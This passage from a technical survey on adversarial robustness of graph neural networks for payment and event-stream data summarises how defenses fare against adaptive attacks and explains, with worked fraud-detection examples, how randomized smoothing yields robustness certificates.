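| SVD-GCN and Jaccard-GCN on static graphs | Yes | Both lost much of their apparent robustness |
| TGN-SVD and TGN-Cosine | No | – |
| T-SHIELD | No | – |
| The four detectors tested on *LoReTTA* | No | – |
| Monitoring changes in node representations | Partly, since TD-PGD limits the rate of change | Significant differences at larger budgets |
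| Detectors for flipped signs | Yes | FlipAttack evaded them with slightly less damage |
| Counting short payment loops | Yes | The attack remained almost as harmful |

None of the defenses for event streams has faced an adaptive attack in these tests, so their best results are upper limits on how well they would do against an informed attacker. Such an attacker does not need full knowledge of the defense, because Mujkanovic and colleagues found that altered graphs designed against one defense often worked against others. They recommend testing every new defense on their collection of altered graphs as a minimum, but the collection covers only static graphs without edge attributes.

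### What certificates cover

A robustness certificate guarantees that no attack in a given set can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Randomized smoothing, a general way to get a certificate, runs a model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the majority vote.

Suppose a bank wants to know whether account B is fraudulent. It makes many copies of the payment log, deletes each payment from each copy with probability 0.9, and runs the model on all of them. In 75% of the copies, the model calls B legitimate. If someone now adds $r$ false payments, a copy contains none of them with probability $0.9^r$, and such a copy is just like a copy of the original log. The share of votes for "legitimate" is therefore at least

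$$0.9^r \times 0.75$$

This is 55% with three false payments and 49% with four, so the bank can be sure that adding three false payments won't change the majority.

This argument does not depend on the amounts or times of the false payments, so it holds whatever they are. It also holds if the attacker alters existing payments, because a copy that omits the altered payments is unaffected. Altering $r$ payments can lower the vote by at most $1 - 0.9^r$, which is 19 percentage points for two payments and 27 for three. The prediction is therefore safe against any changes to the amounts and times of two payments, even changes that reverse the order of events.

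However, the model has to work with a tenth of the data, and protecting against larger attacks leaves it with even less. To guarantee that 100 added payments can't change a prediction with 90% of the vote, the bank would have to delete about 99.4% of the log from each copy. The attacks on event streams add tens of thousands of interactions, far more than this method could cover. The guarantee also assumes a fixed model, so covering poisoning would mean training a separate model on each copy.

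To protect against small numerical changes, a defender can add random noise to payments instead of deleting them. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a class wins a share $p$ of the votes, no change smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual payments. With a standard deviation of $50 per payment and a 99% vote, the prediction is safe against changing one payment by up to $116, or 100 payments by up to $11.60 each.

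The same formula applies to timestamps. It holds for any model, even one whose output changes abruptly when events are reordered. With noise of one hour and a 99% vote, an attacker could delay one payment by up to 2.3 hours without changing the prediction. But in a busy log, an hour of noise would scramble the order of most events, and a model that depends on that order might no longer reach a clear majority.

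Most published certificates for GNNs concern edges and node attributes. The results of Tumlin et al. and Gama et al. cover edge attributes, within the limits described earlier, but not timestamps. There seem to be no published certificates for event times, although randomized smoothing could in principle provide them.
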